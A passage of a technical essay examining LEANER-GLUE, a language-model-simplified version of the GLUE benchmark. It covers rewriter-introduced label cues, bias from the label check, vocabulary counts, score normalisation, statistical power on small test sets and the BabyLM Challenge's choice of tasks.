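| QQP | 363,846 | 318,869 | 87.6% | 40,430 | 35,536 | 87.9% |
| MNLI (matched) | 392,702 | 329,696 | 84.0% | 9,815 | 8,402 | 85.6% |
| MNLI (mismatched) | same | same | same | 9,832 | 8,410 | 85.5% |
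| QNLI | 104,743 | 90,081 | 86.0% | 5,463 | 4,727 | 86.5% |
| RTE | 2,490 | 2,197 | 88.2% | 277 | 267 | 96.4% |
| WNLI | 635 | 545 | 85.8% | 71 | 61 | 85.9% |

Rewriting keeps many more examples than filtering does. The BabyLM filter kept 34% of the RTE training set and 43% of MRPC's, while LEANER-GLUE kept 88% and 74%.

These percentages don't show how often the rewriter succeeded at the first attempt. If 60% of a task's examples pass in the first round and 60% of the rest pass in the second, coverage is 84%, the same as if 84% had passed at once. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of rounds per task. That number matters because each extra round is another chance for a faulty rewrite to be accepted.

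Coverage is lowest on MRPC and STS-B, where the answer often depends on small details that simplification tends to remove. The check itself may also lower coverage on STS-B. The published algorithm requires the predicted label to equal the official one, which makes little sense for similarity scores that can be fractions such as 3.8. The researchers must have rounded the scores or allowed some tolerance, and the coverage depends on how much.

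LEANER-GLUE has no rewritten version of the official test sets, because GLUE keeps those labels private and the procedure needs them to guide the rewriter and check the result. Yang and colleagues therefore split each rewritten validation set at random into two halves, one for choosing settings and one for testing. This leaves about 167 test examples for MRPC and 133 for RTE. On 133 examples, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Yang and colleagues left WNLI, which has about 30 test examples, out of their results. For large tasks such as MNLI, a builder could instead set aside some of the training examples for testing, with little loss.

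### Cues from a rewriter that knows the label

Crowd workers wrote each MNLI hypothesis to fit a given label, and their habits left words in the data that hint at the label. The language model that rewrites examples for LEANER-GLUE is also given the label, so it may add new cues.

Proebsting and Poliak (2024) provide the best evidence on this in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*. They gave three language models the instructions that SNLI crowd workers had received, with a few changes to the output format. Each model wrote one hypothesis per label for about a third of the SNLI captions. To contradict a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, a crowd worker wrote that there are two women in the living room, and GPT-4 wrote that two women are swimming in a pool.

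The researchers then trained two classifiers, Naive Bayes (which combines the evidence from single words) and BERT, on the hypotheses alone. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The researchers also checked the labels of 300 pairs from each source by hand.

| Who wrote the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with | Naive Bayes, hypothesis only | BERT, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
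| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7% | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 92% | 96% |

The hypothesis-only scores of 64% and 72% are for the human-written data. The hypotheses from all three models revealed their labels more often, and GPT-4's did so almost every time.

GPT-4 repeats itself much more than a crowd of people does. The word "swimming" occurs in 16,281 of its hypotheses, and 92% of those are contradictions, about a third of all the contradictions it wrote. In the human data, the most common word that signals contradiction is "sleeping", which occurs in about 3% of contradictions. In the fuller version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak limited Naive Bayes to the ten most informative words. It still scored above 60% on each model's data, but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

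Hypotheses written by the models also seem to contain the same kinds of cues as those written by people. BERT trained on human-written hypotheses correctly classified 88% of GPT-4's, compared with 72% of the human ones. As with the crowd workers, some cue words came from the instructions. "There" and "outdoors", from the example about the two dogs, both signalled entailment in GPT-4's data.

GPT-4's hypotheses had the most accurate labels in this study and also the strongest cues. A label check like the one for LEANER-GLUE would have passed nearly all of them. Such a check may even favour hypotheses with cues, because an obvious "never" or "not" makes a hypothesis easier to label correctly.

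The study tested similar data, not LEANER-GLUE itself. Its models invented their hypotheses, while the LEANER-GLUE rewriter has to keep the content of an existing one. The rewriter can't reuse a stock scene such as a swimming pool, so it probably adds fewer cues. But it keeps many of the cues that the crowd workers left, and a smaller vocabulary could strengthen them. If "asleep", "napping" and "dozing" all become "sleeping", a classifier needs to learn only one word instead of four.

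Yang and colleagues report no hypothesis-only test of LEANER-GLUE, and no later study seems to have run one. The test would take little work because Yang and colleagues have released the data. Until someone runs it, the hypothesis-only scores for the original MNLI can't serve as the baseline for the rewritten version.

### Examples that the label check removes

An example can fail the label check because the rewriting changed the right answer, because the official label was already wrong or debatable, or because the checking model made a mistake. The check removes the example in all three cases.

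In a hypothetical two-label task, the rewriter has made the labels of 100 out of 1,000 examples wrong, and the checking model is correct 90% of the time.

- Of the 900 sound examples, the check keeps 810 and removes 90.
- Of the 100 spoiled examples, it keeps only the 10 on which the checking model errs, because its wrong answer then matches the outdated label.

The share of wrong labels falls from 10% to about 1.2% (10 of 820), so the check is worthwhile. But half of the 180 removed examples were correctly labeled, and these were the hardest for the checking model. The calculation also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the rewriter's. If one model does both jobs, it may misread a sentence the same way twice. If it accepts half of the spoiled examples, 5.8% of the remaining labels (50 of 860) are wrong.

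LEANER-GLUE keeps 87% of CoLA, and the linguistics students in the study by Warstadt and colleagues agreed with 87% of the labels they judged. A checker that agreed with the labels as often as the students did would have removed about 13% of the sentences even without any rewriting. The procedure also dropped 1,413 examples from MNLI's matched validation set. In the same set, Nie and colleagues found 1,599 examples on which only three of five annotators had agreed. Nobody has reported how much the two groups overlap, but anyone with both datasets could check.

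For small models, losing hard and debatable examples does limited harm, and it may raise the highest achievable score by removing wrong labels. The loss matters more when comparing them with large models or people. The checking model would score close to 100% on LEANER-GLUE because of how the benchmark was built, so that score would not be evidence that it had mastered the tasks.

Careful revision avoids this bias. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen benchmarks to reduce label errors and ambiguity. Leading models still failed on some simple tasks, including elementary math word problems. Dropping every question that a leading model got wrong would have removed these valid questions along with the mislabeled ones.

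*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) offers a cheaper compromise. To test how writing style affects scores, the researchers had language models rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of different personas. Two models then checked whether each rewritten question still supported its answer. The researchers used the examples on which the two models disagreed to calculate error bars for the scores. LEANER-GLUE could apply this approach by reporting one score with the doubtful examples and one without them.

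### When rewriting removes what the task tests

CoLA is the task most at risk, because a model asked to use the simplest grammar may correct the unacceptable sentences. Language models tend to over-edit anyway. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes how models that correct grammar also change correct text to make it more fluent.

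The label check catches most rewrites that correct the mistake, because the official label no longer fits. But a rewrite can still pass if it replaces a subtle mistake with an obvious one, as when "many evidence was provided" becomes "proof many was given". The label is still correct, but the sentence now tests basic word order instead of the rule that "evidence" can't follow "many".

Some grammatical mistakes can't be kept when a sentence is rewritten in simpler words. "Betsy buttered at the toast" is wrong because the verb "butter" takes a direct object. A rewriter that avoids this rare verb might produce "Bella put butter at the toast", which is odd because the preposition is wrong. Much of CoLA tests facts about particular verbs, and a list of 2,000 words leaves out many of them. A high score on the rewritten version is therefore weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than the same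 score on the original.

Other tasks can change in similar ways:

- **MRPC:** The original pair about the euro differs in "highest price" and "highest level". If both become "highest", the pair no longer tests whether a model recognises a paraphrase.
- **SST-2:** The label of "hide new secretions from the parental units" is "negative", which is hard to see without the rest of the review. A rewriter that knows the label can solve this by adding a word such as "bad". Coverage of about 96% doesn't show how often this happened.
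- **WNLI:** Nobody can tell which person a pronoun refers to if two people end up with the same name.

Simplification can also change a classifier's answer even when the label is still correct. Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024), in *Simpler becomes Harder*, gave trained classifiers pairs of original and simplified sentences in English, German and Italian. People had written the simplified versions or matched them to the originals. The classifiers changed their predictions on about 20% of the pairs on average, and on up to 50% for English news. In one example, replacing "conference" with "science meeting" changed the predicted emotion.

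Anschütz and colleagues treat these changed predictions as model failures. Some may be correct, because strong simplification can remove part of the content, and the study didn't check which of the two predictions was right. Predictions changed more often with stronger simplification, but the amount of editing explained little of the variation between sentences (the correlation was about 0.34). The choice of words seems to matter more than the number of edits, so even a light rewrite can change a prediction. They also cite Van and colleagues (2021), who found that automatically simplifying the input cut the performance of NLI models by up to 50%. A model fine-tuned on the original GLUE can therefore do badly on rewritten text for reasons unrelated to its abilities, so developers should fine-tune on the version they test on.

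### Testing the hypotheses before and after

Builders can find new cues by training the same hypothesis-only classifier on three sets:

1. all the original examples
2. the original text of the examples that passed the label check
3. the rewritten text of those same examples

Sets 1 and 3 differ in both their examples and the wording, and set 2 separates the two effects. If accuracy rises from set 1 to set 2, the label check has favoured examples with cues, and if it rises from set 2 to set 3, the rewriter has added cues or strengthened old ones. For this comparison, builders need to record which original each rewritten example came from. They should also use the same number of training examples and the same label balance in all three sets, since both affect the classifier's accuracy.

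The classifier has to train on the hypotheses of each set. Prompting a large model without the premise, as in *SEA-NLI*, is not enough.

If the rewriter added cues, builders can run it again without the label and compare the results. It would then be less likely to make the label more obvious, although more rewrites would probably fail the check. Builders can also run a classifier that only counts shared words on the same three sets, and it should do better after simplification.

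### Having people relabel a sample

Checks by language models are a useful first filter but miss too much to replace people. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports a manual review of 80 questions that a language model had generated. The reviewers found six faulty questions, three with wrong labels and three without a correct option. A language model acting as judge flagged five questions, but only three of them were faulty. It missed the other three faulty questions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be very different from half.

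Rewriting can also introduce faults that no rule covers. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) warns that simplifying text with a language model may cause subtle inconsistencies in the core content. A person can find these by comparing the rewrite with the original, but a model that only predicts the rewrite's label may not detect them.

The people who relabel should not know the official label or the model's prediction. Estimating the error rate requires a random sample. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* reviewed the 60 examples per benchmark on which performance had changed the most, which finds faults efficiently but can't show how common they are. With 300 random examples and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.

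Builders should sample each label separately, since errors can concentrate in one of them. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with the labels on 99% to 100% of GPT-4's neutral and contradictory pairs, but on only 84% of its entailment pairs. The sample should also include the original versions, because some of GLUE's own labels are wrong. It should include some examples that failed the check, too. If people find that most of these are sound, the check is mostly removing difficult examples, not faulty ones.

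### Counting words outside the list

The LEANER-GLUE prompt limits the rewriter to 2,000 common words but doesn't list them. The rewriter handles each example separately, without access to the words it used in the others, so the whole dataset can contain many thousands of different words even if each example looks simple. The published procedure doesn't count the different words in the dataset.

A figure for the pretraining text, which went through similar prompts, suggests that the limit did not hold. Yang and colleagues report the entropy of single words, a measure of how unpredictable they are:

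H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

where p(w) is the share of the text that consists of the word w. Entropy is highest when all words are equally common, so a text with 2,000 different words can't exceed log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. The reported value for the simplified natural-language text is 15.55, down from 16.27 for the original. Reaching 15.55 bits would take at least 48,000 different words. Either the researchers calculated something other than the usual entropy, or the rewriter went far beyond 2,000 words. Counting the different words in LEANER-GLUE would settle the matter for the benchmark.

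Anyone building a new rewrite of GLUE should start from a fixed word list and specify whether it includes inflected forms, names and numbers. A short program can then find every word outside the list and send the examples containing those words back to the language model for another rewrite. The builders can report the share of words still outside the list and the share of examples that contain at least one such word.

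### Comparing how the two versions rank models

The last check is whether models come out in roughly the same order on the original and the rewritten version. One measure is Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of models that both versions rank in the same order and D the number they rank in opposite orders, assuming no ties. Ten models form 45 pairs. If two of these pairs swap places, τ is (43 − 2) / 45, or 0.91.

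Two large studies found that rewording questions barely changes such rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the original questions and five GPT-4o mini paraphrases of each. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, but τ was above 0.9 for every benchmark. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.997.

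These results are less reassuring for a simplified GLUE than they look, because both studies used paraphrases meant to be as hard as the originals and compared models of very different ability. In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in about the same order. Small models of similar size may differ by only two or three points, so chance alone can reorder them. Anyone building a simplified GLUE can estimate this effect by splitting the original test set in half and comparing the model rankings on the two halves.

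A stable ranking also doesn't show that the questions are equally hard. In the data that Xiao and Cheng analysed, paraphrasing made HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, about 21 points harder even for models that had not memorised it. A simplified version is meant to separate models that lack vocabulary from models that lack other abilities, so perfect agreement with the original ranking wouldn't be ideal. Yang and colleagues published only LEANER-GLUE scores for their models, so their results can't show how the two versions compare.

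Comparing model rankings on the original and simplified GLUE is most informative when the models include some larger ones that already know GLUE's rare words. Simplification should leave the ranking of these larger models roughly unchanged. If only the small models' ranking changes, and by more than chance would explain, unfamiliar words probably lowered some of their scores on the original. If the larger models' ranking changes too, the rewriting has probably changed what the tasks measure.

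## Reading the scores of weak models

Yang and colleagues used LEANER-GLUE, their simplified version of GLUE, to compare four kinds of network, each with about 14 million parameters. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. LLAMA reads from left to right and predicts the next token. XLNET predicts the tokens of a text in varying orders. MAMBA also predicts the next token, but it keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing words with one another.

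They fine-tuned each network from three starting points: after pretraining on simplified text, after pretraining on the original text, and with random weights. Each score is an average over five random seeds. The tasks are listed from largest training set to smallest.

| Pretraining | Network | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | STS-B | MRPC | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
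| Simple text | BERT | 77.3 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 38.2 | 76.5 | 77.6 | 57.3 | 0.861 |
| Simple text | LLAMA | 75.3 | 84.4 | 80.7 | 88.7 | 24.5 | 67.0 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 0.678 |
| Simple text | XLNET | 79.8 | 87.5 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 34.5 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 60.0 | 0.963 |
| Simple text | MAMBA | 73.3 | 84.8 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 25.2 | 59.8 | 68.9 | 52.2 | 0.590 |
| Original text | BERT | 75.0 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 85.9 | 31.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 52.1 | 0.729 |
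| Original text | LLAMA | 72.3 | 83.2 | 79.5 | 83.1 | 20.1 | 65.6 | 72.7 | 52.2 | 0.558 |
| Original text | XLNET | 79.4 | 87.0 | 83.9 | 89.5 | 22.3 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 62.5 | 0.900 |
| Original text | MAMBA | 71.7 | 83.0 | 68.7 | 88.3 | 22.6 | 32.1 | 68.3 | 52.8 | 0.470 |
| None | BERT | 60.7 | 71.2 | 61.9 | 76.8 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 68.8 | 48.5 | 0.071 |
| None | LLAMA | 66.1 | 80.7 | 67.1 | 80.9 | 12.9 | 35.5 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 0.301 |
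| None | XLNET | 68.3 | 77.1 | 60.7 | 77.2 | 11.0 | 17.4 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 0.212 |
| None | MAMBA | 61.3 | 74.6 | 58.9 | 84.8 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 69.6 | 46.3 | 0.118 |

### What fine-tuning achieves without pretraining

A LLAMA network trained only on the labelled examples, without pretraining, scores 80.7 on QQP and 66.1 on MNLI. Pretraining on simple text raises these scores only to 84.4 and 75.3. Both tasks have more than 300,000 training examples, enough for a network to learn many useful words and cues from scratch. In the study of shuffled text, RoBERTa without pretraining scored almost the same as the LLAMA network without pretraining on the original versions of both tasks.

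CoLA and STS-B, which have only a few thousand training examples each, separate the two LLAMA networks far better. Pretraining nearly doubles both scores, from 12.9 to 24.5 and from 35.5 to 67.0. But a small training set alone doesn't make a task informative. RTE and MRPC are even smaller, yet pretraining on simple text adds only 1.8 and 3.4 points, because LLAMA stays close to guessing on both. On MRPC, MAMBA does slightly worse with either kind of pretraining than without any, contrary to the paper's claim that pretrained models beat unpretrained ones on every task.

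The score without pretraining also depends on the fine-tuning setup. In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, which used seven GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, an unpretrained 28-million-parameter model scored 36.0 on MNLI, barely above the majority baseline of 33.1. A smaller fine-tuning set could explain this, and so could the model's 30 layers, which are hard to train from scratch. Developers therefore need to fine-tune an unpretrained copy of their own model on the same data instead of using a score from another paper.

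In that study, always giving the majority answer averaged 57.3 over the seven tasks, the unpretrained model 61.1 and the pretrained one 67.4. Pretraining made almost no difference on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, where the model scored 59.0 without it and 59.1 with it. On the pronoun task WSC, pretraining lowered the score from 65.5 to 62.5.

### Where the average puts its zero

The last column of the LEANER-GLUE results is not the ordinary GLUE average. Yang and colleagues first rescale every task score:

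rescaled score = (score − lowest in column) / (highest in column − lowest in column)

They then average the eight results, a method called min-max normalisation. The table works this out for BERT with simple pretraining. For comparison, the last two columns use a measured floor, the best score that any of the four networks reached without pretraining:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling here is 100 for every task, since nobody has measured a human ceiling for LEANER-GLUE.

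| Task | BERT | Lowest | Highest | Min-max | Measured floor | Share of the way to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 38.2 | 7.1 | 38.2 | 1.00 | 14.1 | 0.28 |
| SST-2 | 88.4 | 76.8 | 89.5 | 0.91 | 84.8 | 0.24 |
| MRPC | 77.6 | 68.3 | 85.3 | 0.55 | 72.6 | 0.18 |
| QQP | 86.6 | 71.2 | 87.5 | 0.94 | 80.7 | 0.31 |
| STS-B | 76.5 | 14.0 | 80.6 | 0.94 | 35.5 | 0.64 |
| MNLI | 77.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 0.87 | 68.3 | 0.28 |
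| QNLI | 84.4 | 58.9 | 84.4 | 1.00 | 67.1 | 0.53 |
| RTE | 57.3 | 46.3 | 62.5 | 0.68 | 52.8 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.861** | | **0.32** |

The min-max average sets zero at the worst network's score on each task, rather than at chance. Zero is 60.7 on MNLI, where guessing would score 33, and 46.3 on RTE, which is below chance. The best of these small networks on each task gets 1.00, so BERT gets 1.00 on CoLA for a score of 38.2. BERT's average of 0.861 means that it did well compared with the other eleven networks. By the second method, it covered about a third of the distance between the best unpretrained network and a perfect score.

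A min-max average also changes when someone adds or removes a model. Without the four unpretrained networks, BERT's score falls from 0.861 to 0.785, and the score of MAMBA pretrained on the original text falls from 0.470 to 0.127, although none of their answers have changed. The ranking of the eight pretrained networks stays the same here, but that isn't guaranteed when scores compare models with one another. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that removing a low-ranked model could change the leader of HELM, a large benchmark that ranks models by how often they beat the others.

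Rescaling every task's scores to the same range also gives noisy tasks extra weight. Across the twelve networks, RTE scores span 16 points and STS-B scores span 67, so one point on RTE moves the average as much as about four points on STS-B.

The choice of floor matters just as much in the second method. On the original MNLI, the pretrained 28-million-parameter model scored 61.9%. That is 49% of the way from the majority baseline to the 92% that people reach, but less than 1% of the way if the floor is the 61.7% that a T5 model got from hypotheses alone. The second figure is too harsh, because a small model finds fewer of the cues than T5 does. The fairer floor, here and for LEANER-GLUE, is the score of a copy of the small model that sees only the hypotheses.

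### How far chance can move a score

The LEANER-GLUE test set for RTE has about 133 questions. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / N]

The standard error is how far the score would typically move if the test used other questions of the same kind. For an accuracy of p = 0.6 on N = 133 questions, it is 4.2 points.

XLNET scored 60.0 on RTE with simple pretraining and 62.5 with original pretraining, a difference of about three questions. Both versions answered the same questions, so the right comparison looks only at those on which they disagree. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend McNemar's test for this:

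χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of questions that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. χ² has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the models disagree on 27 questions and split them 15 to 12, χ² is 0.33. A lead of three questions can't be significant on this test, because χ² is highest when the models disagree on only three questions and one model gets all three right, and even then it is only 3.

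Averaging over five fine-tuning seeds does not solve the problem, because every run uses the same 133 questions, and a set that happens to suit one model will favor it in all five runs. Averaging does reduce the effect of lucky guesses. In the best case, where the five runs succeed on unrelated questions, it cuts the standard error of each score to 1.9 points and that of the difference to 2.7, still more than the 2.5 points between the two versions. Yang and colleagues also used a single seed for pretraining and tested only one pretrained copy of each network per corpus, so nobody knows how much a different pretraining seed would have changed the scores.

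A test can also be too small to detect a real difference. If two models disagree on a fifth of the 133 questions, the true gap between them must be about 11 points for McNemar's test to detect it 80% of the time. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points would take about 2,500 questions. Card and colleagues found the same problem in the official GLUE test sets, which are much larger. For MRPC, which has 1,725 pairs in the official test set and 167 in LEANER-GLUE's, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing model by 1.6 points on the official set for the difference to be detectable. The average published improvement was 0.6 points.

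WNLI has only about 31 test examples, which gives a standard error of 9 points, so Yang and colleagues left it out. The standard error formula is also unreliable with so few examples. A model that got all 31 right would have a standard error of zero, as if its ability were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For 31 correct answers out of 31, the Wilson interval is 89% to 100%. For 80 out of 133, it is 52% to 68%, almost the same as the ordinary interval.

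The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. MNLI has three hypotheses for each premise, so a model that misreads the premise may get all three wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes a correction that treats such questions as a cluster.

Some studies find that small tests rank models well. Perlitz and colleagues dropped nine tenths of HELM's examples and got nearly the same ranking, although models close in rank often swapped places even on the full set. Small models of the same size are usually close in rank. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared models with 8 billion parameters on 25 questions from a knowledge test and found that more than half of the pairwise rankings were unlikely to match those on the full test.

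### Whether pretraining on simple text helps

Yang and colleagues conclude that simple text makes small models learn more efficiently. The table shows how many points each network gained from simple pretraining over original pretraining. The standard errors are for BERT's score with simple pretraining. They are rough for CoLA and STS-B, which are scored by correlation. For the other tasks, they are calculated as if the scores were accuracies.

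| Task | Test examples | Standard error | BERT | LLAMA | XLNET | MAMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 452 | 4 | +7.2 | +4.4 | +12.2 | +2.6 |
| SST-2 | 421 | 1.6 | +2.5 | +5.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| MRPC | 167 | 3.2 | +0.8 | −0.1 | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| QQP | 17,768 | 0.3 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| STS-B | 548 | 2 | +2.5 | +1.4 | +0.6 | +27.7 |
| MNLI | 4,201 | 0.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
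| QNLI | 2,363 | 0.7 | +1.7 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +6.8 |
| RTE | 133 | 4.3 | +5.2 | +1.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |

The average rose for all four networks, and scores were higher with simple text in 27 of the 32 comparisons. These include all twelve comparisons on QQP, MNLI and QNLI, which have the largest test sets. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though many of the individual differences are too small to be reliable. The size of the gain is less certain, because about three quarters of XLNET's rise in the average comes from CoLA and over 40% of MAMBA's comes from STS-B.

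The simple corpus has 71 million tokens and the original has 100 million, so the simple one is 29% smaller. The paper gives the reduction as 41%, which is how much larger the original is. Without the code and mathematics, which the four networks did not train on, the natural-language parts have about 55 million and 82 million tokens, a reduction of a third. Each network trained for the same number of steps on both corpora, so the simple text reduced the amount of data but not the computing time.

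Two details of the setup favoured simple text. All the networks used a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens fitted to the simplified corpus, so it probably splits the rarer words of the original text into more pieces. The researchers also stopped training LLAMA and MAMBA after 1,000 steps, when they began to overfit the simple text but were still improving slightly on the original.

The more serious problem is that the same kind of prompt produced both the simple pretraining text and the test. A network pretrained on simple text has already been trained on "FR country" and the 52 permitted first names, while one pretrained on original text is first trained on them in fine-tuning. The gain could come from this earlier exposure to the rewriter's conventions. Testing the same networks on the original GLUE would help show whether it does, but Yang and colleagues tested them only on LEANER-GLUE.

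Other studies suggest that the match between training and test text matters a lot. The models that Deshpande and colleagues pretrained on filtered text outscored those pretrained on ordinary text by much more on filtered GLUE than on full GLUE. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* provides a cleaner test. It used Llama 3.1 8B to simplify 2 billion tokens of educational web pages paragraph by paragraph, pretrained models on either the original or the simplified text, and fine-tuned them on unsimplified tasks.

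| Parameters (millions) | Original text | Simplified text |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 67.4 | 67.1 |
| 58 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| 79 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| 124 | 68.9 | 69.7 |
| 256 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| 500 | 71.2 | 70.8 |

Training on simplified text gave higher scores at three model sizes and lower scores at three, by less than a point each time. The simplified text had 14% fewer tokens, so it was no worse as training material, but it did not show the clear advantage seen on LEANER-GLUE. The smallest of these models is twice as large as Yang's networks and was trained on far more text, so simplified text could still benefit 14-million-parameter models. Developers could check this with a test simplified by people or by a different language model. If the gain also appeared on that test, the original rewriter's style could not explain it.

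### Choosing tests with a clear signal

Developers of small models can also check in advance which tests are worth running. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose comparing how far a test spreads models apart with how much its scores fluctuate during training:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints / their mean score

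A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The signal comes from a group of models trained with similar amounts of computation. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise.

To see whether this ratio is useful, they took models with 60 to 750 million parameters, trained on 25 corpora. They checked how often a test ranked two corpora in the same order for these models as for models with a billion parameters. The ratio explained 63% of the variation in agreement between tests, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted agreement well. A large test set does not guarantee a good ratio. BoolQ, the yes-or-no task from SuperGLUE, has little sampling error, but its scores jump from one checkpoint to the next.

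The results table doesn't include the checkpoint scores for LEANER-GLUE, but dividing the spread of the eight pretrained networks' scores by the standard error gives a crude substitute. QQP scores span only 4.5 points, but that is about 17 standard errors. RTE scores span 10.4 points, or 2.4 standard errors. Eight equally good models could easily spread that far by chance, so the RTE column is almost useless for judging which pretrained network is better.

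Heineman and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Dropping noisy parts of a test.** The 16 best subjects of MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, ranked the corpora more reliably than the whole benchmark did, by 2.6 percentage points.
- **Averaging several checkpoints.** For the average of all 30 benchmarks, this raised the share of correct rankings from 68.9% to 71.3%.
- **Replacing accuracy with bits per byte.** This is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. With 150-million-parameter models, it raised the share of correct rankings from 77.0% to 83.7% on the same average.

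Bits per byte is useful because it can show gradual progress that accuracy misses. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 40% while a wrong answer stays at 45%, the model is still marked wrong. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a set of tests scored in bits per byte that gives a usable signal for models with 190 million parameters.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, reached a similar conclusion with 26 models of 2 billion parameters in four languages. They judged each scoring method by whether scores rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. The probability of the correct answer was the better score in 93% of comparisons, and accuracy in only 6%. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, accuracy's share rose to 37%. The choice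 of evaluation setup can largely reverse a ranking, as it did for six Norwegian models (Kendall's tau of −0.6 between two setups). For accuracy, rescaling from the random baseline or not rescaling gave clearer results than min-max rescaling.

These studies prompted their models instead of fine-tuning them, so their figures may not carry over to GLUE. Entailment also looks like a poor choice for prompted models. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, tracked a 3-billion-parameter model through training and found extremely unstable scores on two entailment tasks. With a fine-tuned classifier, developers can record both accuracy and the probability of the correct label without running the model again, then check which measure ranks their models more consistently.

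A clear signal in the scores can still come from a shortcut. If models gradually learn that "never" indicates contradiction, their MNLI scores will rise smoothly and rank them consistently. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a setup can pass all their checks while measuring something narrow. Calculating the signal-to-noise ratio separately for the examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong would show whether the signal remains when such cues are misleading.

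## GLUE tasks and grammar tests in the BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. Children are exposed to fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while large models train on trillions. Since 2023, the limit has been 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the challenge's engineering aim as finding more efficient training methods and its scientific aim as understanding how people learn syntax from limited input. The organisers test each entry on GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks with fine-tuning and on minimal pairs without fine-tuning, so readers can compare the two kinds of results for the same small models.

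At first, the budget limited the amount of text but not how many times a model could go through it. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, made more than 450 passes through the 100 million words, and more than 2,000 through the smaller corpus. Since 2025, the organisers have also counted repeats, capping the total at a billion words in the main track and 100 million in the smaller one, or about ten passes. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps this rule for 2026 and adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

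### The seven fine-tuning tasks

In 2023 and 2024, the challenge used seven GLUE tasks (all except STS-B and WNLI) and three from SuperGLUE. Seven of the ten remain in 2026: MRPC, QQP and MNLI from GLUE; BoolQ, MultiRC and WSC from SuperGLUE; and RTE, which is in both.

In 2025, the organisers cut back the GLUE tasks after entrants complained about the resources fine-tuning required. They first tried prompting the models instead, but Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. The organisers therefore kept fine-tuning but limited each training set to 10,000 examples. They also dropped one task from each pair whose scores were consistently highly correlated. For example, they dropped QNLI because its scores were correlated with those on MNLI.

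The tasks they dropped include CoLA, the GLUE task most sensitive to word order. They may have considered it redundant because BLiMP, their main set of minimal pairs, also tests grammar. But CoLA separated the models better than most of the remaining tasks. Among the leading entries and baselines of 2023, CoLA scores ranged from 0 to 0.59 and QQP scores from 0.66 to 0.88. None of the seven remaining tasks requires a model to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, so knowledge of grammar now affects a model's score almost entirely through the minimal pairs.

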